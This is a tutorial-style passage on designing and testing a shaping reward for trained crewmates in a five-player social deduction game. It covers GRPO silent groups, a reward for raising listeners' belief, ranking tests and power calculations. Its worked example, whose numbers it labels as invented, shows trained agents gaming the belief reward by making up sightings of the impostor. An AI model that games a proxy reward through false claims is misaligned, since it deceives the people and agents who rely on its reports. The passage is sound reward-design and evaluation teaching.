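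False claims seemed to help persuade the simulated juror but not British adults. The juror may simply have been more gullible, but the supply of true evidence may also explain the difference. A model arguing about politics can always find another accurate fact, while a prosecutor with a short list of evidence soon runs out and can add something new only by inventing it. A crewmate who was alone in the cafeteria when Purple sabotaged the engine room also has little true evidence to offer.

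## Designing a reward for one game and testing it

Suppose a designer wants the crewmates in the five-player game to eject Purple more often without lying more. The designer trains them with GRPO in groups of eight games from the same starting position, and has a log of every player's locations. The numbers for this game are invented, while those credited to a study are real.

### How often the outcome teaches nothing

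The designer first trains crewmates on the outcome alone, and they win 50% of their games. If they win from a given position with probability p, and G is the group size, the chance of a *silent* group, in which every game ends the same way and GRPO learns nothing, is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

At p = 0.5 and G = 8, 0.8% of groups are silent if every position has the same win rate. The share is higher here because win rates differ between positions. In 30% of positions, a crewmate saw Purple leave the engine room, and the crewmates win 90% of the time. In 40%, somebody has a partial clue, and the crewmates win half the time. In the remaining 30%, nobody saw anything useful, and the crewmates win 10% of the time. The average win rate is still 50%, but 26% of groups are silent, so the designer has to count silent groups directly instead of estimating them from the average.

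In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) applied the formula to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's success rates on 215,608 maths problems. They calculated that 44% of groups would be silent at a group size of eight. This share also changes during training, and *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports a run in which it peaked at 85%.

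Some remedies don't change the reward, so the designer should try them first. Using groups of 16 would cut the share of silent groups in this game to 11%. The designer can also discard silent groups and sample new ones, which *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists among several methods. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, this method improved results on the hardest problems fastest, but it took 3.5 times as many samples.

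Half of the silent groups here consist of eight losses, nearly all from positions where nobody saw anything. An intermediate reward would break those ties, but it would mostly reward lucky guesses and made-up claims, because no crewmate in those games has honest evidence to offer. The better reason for shaping is that, in the other 74% of groups, GRPO gives every message in a won game the same credit.

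### Choosing the signal

| Signal | What the designer must know or have | Running cost | Exploit to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the true impostor | The impostor's identity; listeners' output probabilities | One short query per listener after each message | Invented evidence |
| Influence in any direction | Listeners' output probabilities | Several reruns of each listener per message | Turning listeners against the wrong player |
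| Votes before and after a message | The impostor's identity, to reward only correct votes | Two votes per listener per message | Longer or more confident messages; invented evidence |
| A wanted reply from the next player | A list of wanted replies; a model of the next player | Scoring several replies per message | Persuading only the next speaker, perhaps of something false |
| A judge's credit for each message | Finished transcripts | One long judge call per game, plus training a reward model | Writing to the judge's taste |
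| Lie detector | Labelled lies; often the speaker's activations | Low per message, but needs retraining as messages change | Lies the detector misses |
| Claims checked against the log | A record of who was where and could see what | One call per message to extract claims | Vague claims and misleading truths |

The designer chooses belief in the true impostor, because the training program knows who that is and the readings are less noisy than votes.

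Rewarding votes as well would partly count the same effect twice. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) develops eight checks for reward functions and applies them to research on self-driving cars. One check is for redundant terms. Another is for missing terms, since a reward is unaffected by anything it omits. This reward omits honesty, which the designer accepts in the first version to keep the log as an independent test.

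### Writing the reward

Each message m by a learning crewmate gets the advantage

$$A_m = \frac{R - \bar R}{\sigma_R} + \operatorname{clip}\big(\lambda\,(g_m - \bar g),\,-c,\,c\big)$$

The first term is the usual GRPO advantage for the outcome R, and it is zero in a silent group. In the second term, g_m is the rise in the listeners' average belief that Purple is guilty from just before the message to just after it, and ḡ is the group's average rise per message. "Clip" limits the result to between −c and c.

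Suppose λ = 0.5 and c = 0.15, and Red's report raises Green's and Yellow's beliefs from 0.25 to 0.40, while the average message raises them by 0.03. The belief part is then 0.5 × (0.15 − 0.03) = 0.06. In a group with four wins and four losses, the outcome part is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The designer adjusts λ until the belief part makes up about 15% of the total size of the advantages, which is roughly its share at the best weight in Liu and colleagues' persuasion experiments.

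Adding the belief reward to the outcome first and standardising the total, as ordinary GRPO would, causes trouble in silent groups. As *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) shows for a different added reward, the variance of the total depends on the variance of each part. When all eight outcomes are equal, only the belief part varies, and dividing by its standard deviation cancels the weight:

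$$\frac{\lambda g_i - \lambda \bar g}{\lambda \sigma_g} = \frac{g_i - \bar g}{\sigma_g}$$

A weight of 0.01 would then produce the same update as a weight of 1. The designer would think the belief reward was negligible while it determined the update for a quarter of the groups.

The design leaves out the closing deduction because it would cancel the belief reward under GRPO. Without that deduction, the designer has to rely on tests instead of a theorem.

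Red and Blue learn, while Green and Yellow are fixed models drawn for each game from a pool of four. The program reads beliefs only from Green and Yellow, so Red and Blue can't raise their reward by agreeing on a private code. The designer keeps two more models out of training.

### Deciding in advance what counts as failure

Knox and colleagues advise designers to define the true reward and the shaping reward separately and to report the return from each. They judged that 13 of the 19 driving publications they reviewed used shaping. They examined eight of those closely, and none explicitly separated the two rewards. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) bases reward terms on stated objectives instead of intermediate behaviour, to make exploitation less likely.

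Trial and error is acceptable for a shaping reward, in the view of Knox and colleagues, because shaping is part of the solution. Adjusting the definition of success to suit the trained agent is not. The designer therefore writes down three conditions before training, any of which means the reward has failed:

- The win rate is not significantly higher than with the outcome reward alone.
- False claims per game rise by more than a quarter.
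- The gain in wins disappears with listeners that weren't used in training.

### Ranking games by reward and by hand

The easiest way to test a reward function is to check, without training an agent, whether it ranks outcomes as people would. Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Everyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions the researchers could evaluate scored the crash higher.

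Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned such comparisons into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

P is the number of pairs of episodes that the reward and the person rank the same way, and Q the number they rank in opposite ways. X₀ counts pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ pairs tied only in the person's ranking. The score runs from −1 to 1. For the five-player game, the procedure is:

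1. Pick twelve games from the same starting position, with behaviour as varied as possible. (Potential-based shaping is guaranteed not to change the coefficient only if the episodes being compared start alike.)
2. Ask people to rank them without seeing the rewards. Zhang and colleagues told their raters not to give a game a high score merely because the villagers had won, which is a sensible instruction here too.
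3. Rank the games by total reward, calculate the coefficient and read the pairs on which the rankings disagree.

Six wins and six losses make 66 pairs of games. The outcome reward ties 30 of them, so it can't score above 0.74 even if people prefer every won game to every lost one. Suppose it matches people's preferences on 33 of the other 36 pairs, for a score of 0.62. If the belief reward then orders 24 of the 30 tied pairs as people do, the totals are 57 matches and 9 mismatches, and the score rises to 0.73.

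Twelve episodes may be enough to test a reward. Muslimani and colleagues found that in Hungry Thirsty, the food-and-water game that Booth and colleagues used, scores from 12 episodes correlated highly with scores from 1,200. Eleven practitioners picked the better of two rewards 93% of the time with the coefficient and 65% of the time without it. However, the ranking that stood in for an expert's came from the game's own performance measure, so it was less noisy than a person's would be.

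*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a person's judgments of video clips instead. Practitioners set eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad in 63% of trials when the practitioner had seen the coefficient and 20% when they had not. With only six people in one group and five in the other, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

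*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) relies on the coefficient because training a policy to test a reward takes a lot of computation. But a ranking covers only the games the designer already has, and training will produce different ones, so the designer should repeat the ranking on games played by the trained crewmates. *RDA* (2026) automates a similar inspection for simulated robots by using a model to check for unwanted behaviour after training. This requires a full training run for each candidate reward.

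### Editing a single message

To find loopholes, Knox and colleagues suggest taking an episode with unwanted behaviour, changing it just enough to remove that behaviour, and scoring both versions. If the unwanted version gets more reward, the reward function probably has a loophole. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that checking by hand whether a reward encourages bad behaviour is impractical in a domain as complex as driving. Checking is much easier with text, because the designer can replace one sentence and ask the listeners again.

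The designer takes 200 highly rewarded messages and prepares two replacements for each. One is an honest version, such as "I suspect Purple, but I didn't see anything," which keeps the accusation but removes any claim the speaker couldn't support. The other is a neutral message, "I have nothing to add yet." Green and Yellow read each version in a fresh copy of the game, then report their beliefs and vote. The difference in beliefs and votes between the original and neutral versions is the message's effect, and the difference between the original and honest versions is what the unsupported claim added.

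This also addresses a limitation that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in their influence scores. The scores show that other players were swayed, but not whether evidence, clarity, repetition, confidence or a quirk of the listening model swayed them.

### New listeners and the game log

Zhang and colleagues tested their trained model against nine opponents, but they changed only the wolves, not the fellow villagers the model had to persuade. The designer here should replace Green and Yellow with the two reserved models, replace Purple as well in a separate test, and report each model's results separately.

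Across the nine opponents, the villagers' win rate had a correlation of about 0.9 with their accuracy at identifying roles, but only about 0.5 with how often other players followed their voting intentions (calculated from the published figures). Nine data points are few, but the weaker correlation is a reason not to treat this influence as a substitute for wins.

For the honesty test, a program extracts every factual claim from the crewmates' messages and checks against the log whether the event happened and whether the speaker could have seen it. If Red says "I saw Purple in the engine room" but was in the cafeteria at the time, the report is false even if Purple was in the engine room. The designer counts false claims per game and checks a sample of the program's decisions by hand.

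### Comparing win rates

The last test compares the final win rate with and without shaping, using the same starting positions and the same opponents. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between win rates p₁ and p₂ with a two-sided 5% test, each arm needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

games. The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. For 50% against 55%,

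$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.25 + 0.2475)}{0.0025} \approx 1{,}560$$

A ten-point difference would need only about 385 games per arm, and a two-point difference about 9,800.

This formula accounts for chance in the test games but not in training. When Zhang and colleagues repeated one role-reading experiment with four random seeds, the gains ranged from 14.8 to 35.7 points. The designer therefore trains five models in each arm and plays 312 games with each. If win rates vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error of the comparison rises from 1.8 to 2.6 points, and a five-point gain no longer reaches two standard errors. Adding training runs would then reduce the standard error more than adding games.

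### A result that fails

After training, the designer gets these results:

| Measure | Outcome only | Belief reward added |
|---|---|---|
| Average rise in belief per message, training listeners | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Average rise in belief per message, new listeners | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Win rate, 1,560 games each | 50.4% | 51.0% |
| False claims per game | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The reward has failed on both wins and honesty, although the result would look like a success if judged only by the belief reward. The difference in wins is 0.6 points, with a 95% interval from about −2.9 to 4.1 before allowing for variation between training runs. On twelve games from the new crewmates, the ranking coefficient is 0.18.

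The other tests help locate the fault. Beliefs rose almost as much with new listeners, so the crewmates haven't simply learned the quirks of the old ones. In the editing test, messages with an invented sighting raised belief by 0.22 on average, while the honest versions raised it by 0.03 and the neutral ones didn't change it. Most of the extra false claims came from positions where nobody saw anything. The readings just before the vote were about the same in both arms, because Purple denied the sightings and the listeners' beliefs drifted back.

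The designer should change the signal before touching λ, the cap or the listeners. A message's rise in belief should count as zero unless all its factual claims agree with the log. Lowering λ would shrink the reward for honest and invented evidence alike, so inventing would still earn more. The cap doesn't help either, because an invented sighting earns 0.5 × (0.22 − 0.08) = 0.07, less than half the limit. The inventions have also raised the group average, so an honest statement of suspicion now earns 0.5 × (0.03 − 0.08) = −0.025, which trains crewmates not to admit that they saw nothing.

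Once the log affects the reward, it is no longer an independent test, so people should read a sample of messages from each new run, looking particularly for claims too vague to check and true statements that mislead.

A lie that wins the game will still increase the outcome reward. If false claims remain frequent, the designer can subtract a penalty k from the outcome reward for each one. Knox and colleagues judge such numbers by finding the point at which two choices have the same expected reward. For each of the nine driving rewards, they calculated the crash rate above which leaving the car parked would score better than driving. Every threshold was at least as high as their rough estimate of the crash rate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. In the five-player game, winning is worth 2 more than losing, so a lie raises the expected reward whenever it raises the chance of winning by more than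 k/2. With a penalty of 0.2, a lie still raises the expected reward if it adds more than 10 percentage points to the chance of winning.

If false claims fall back under the corrected reward but the win rate is still flat, the designer should drop that reward and return to the outcome reward with larger groups, because the belief readings would be adding overhead and risk without helping the model win more games.
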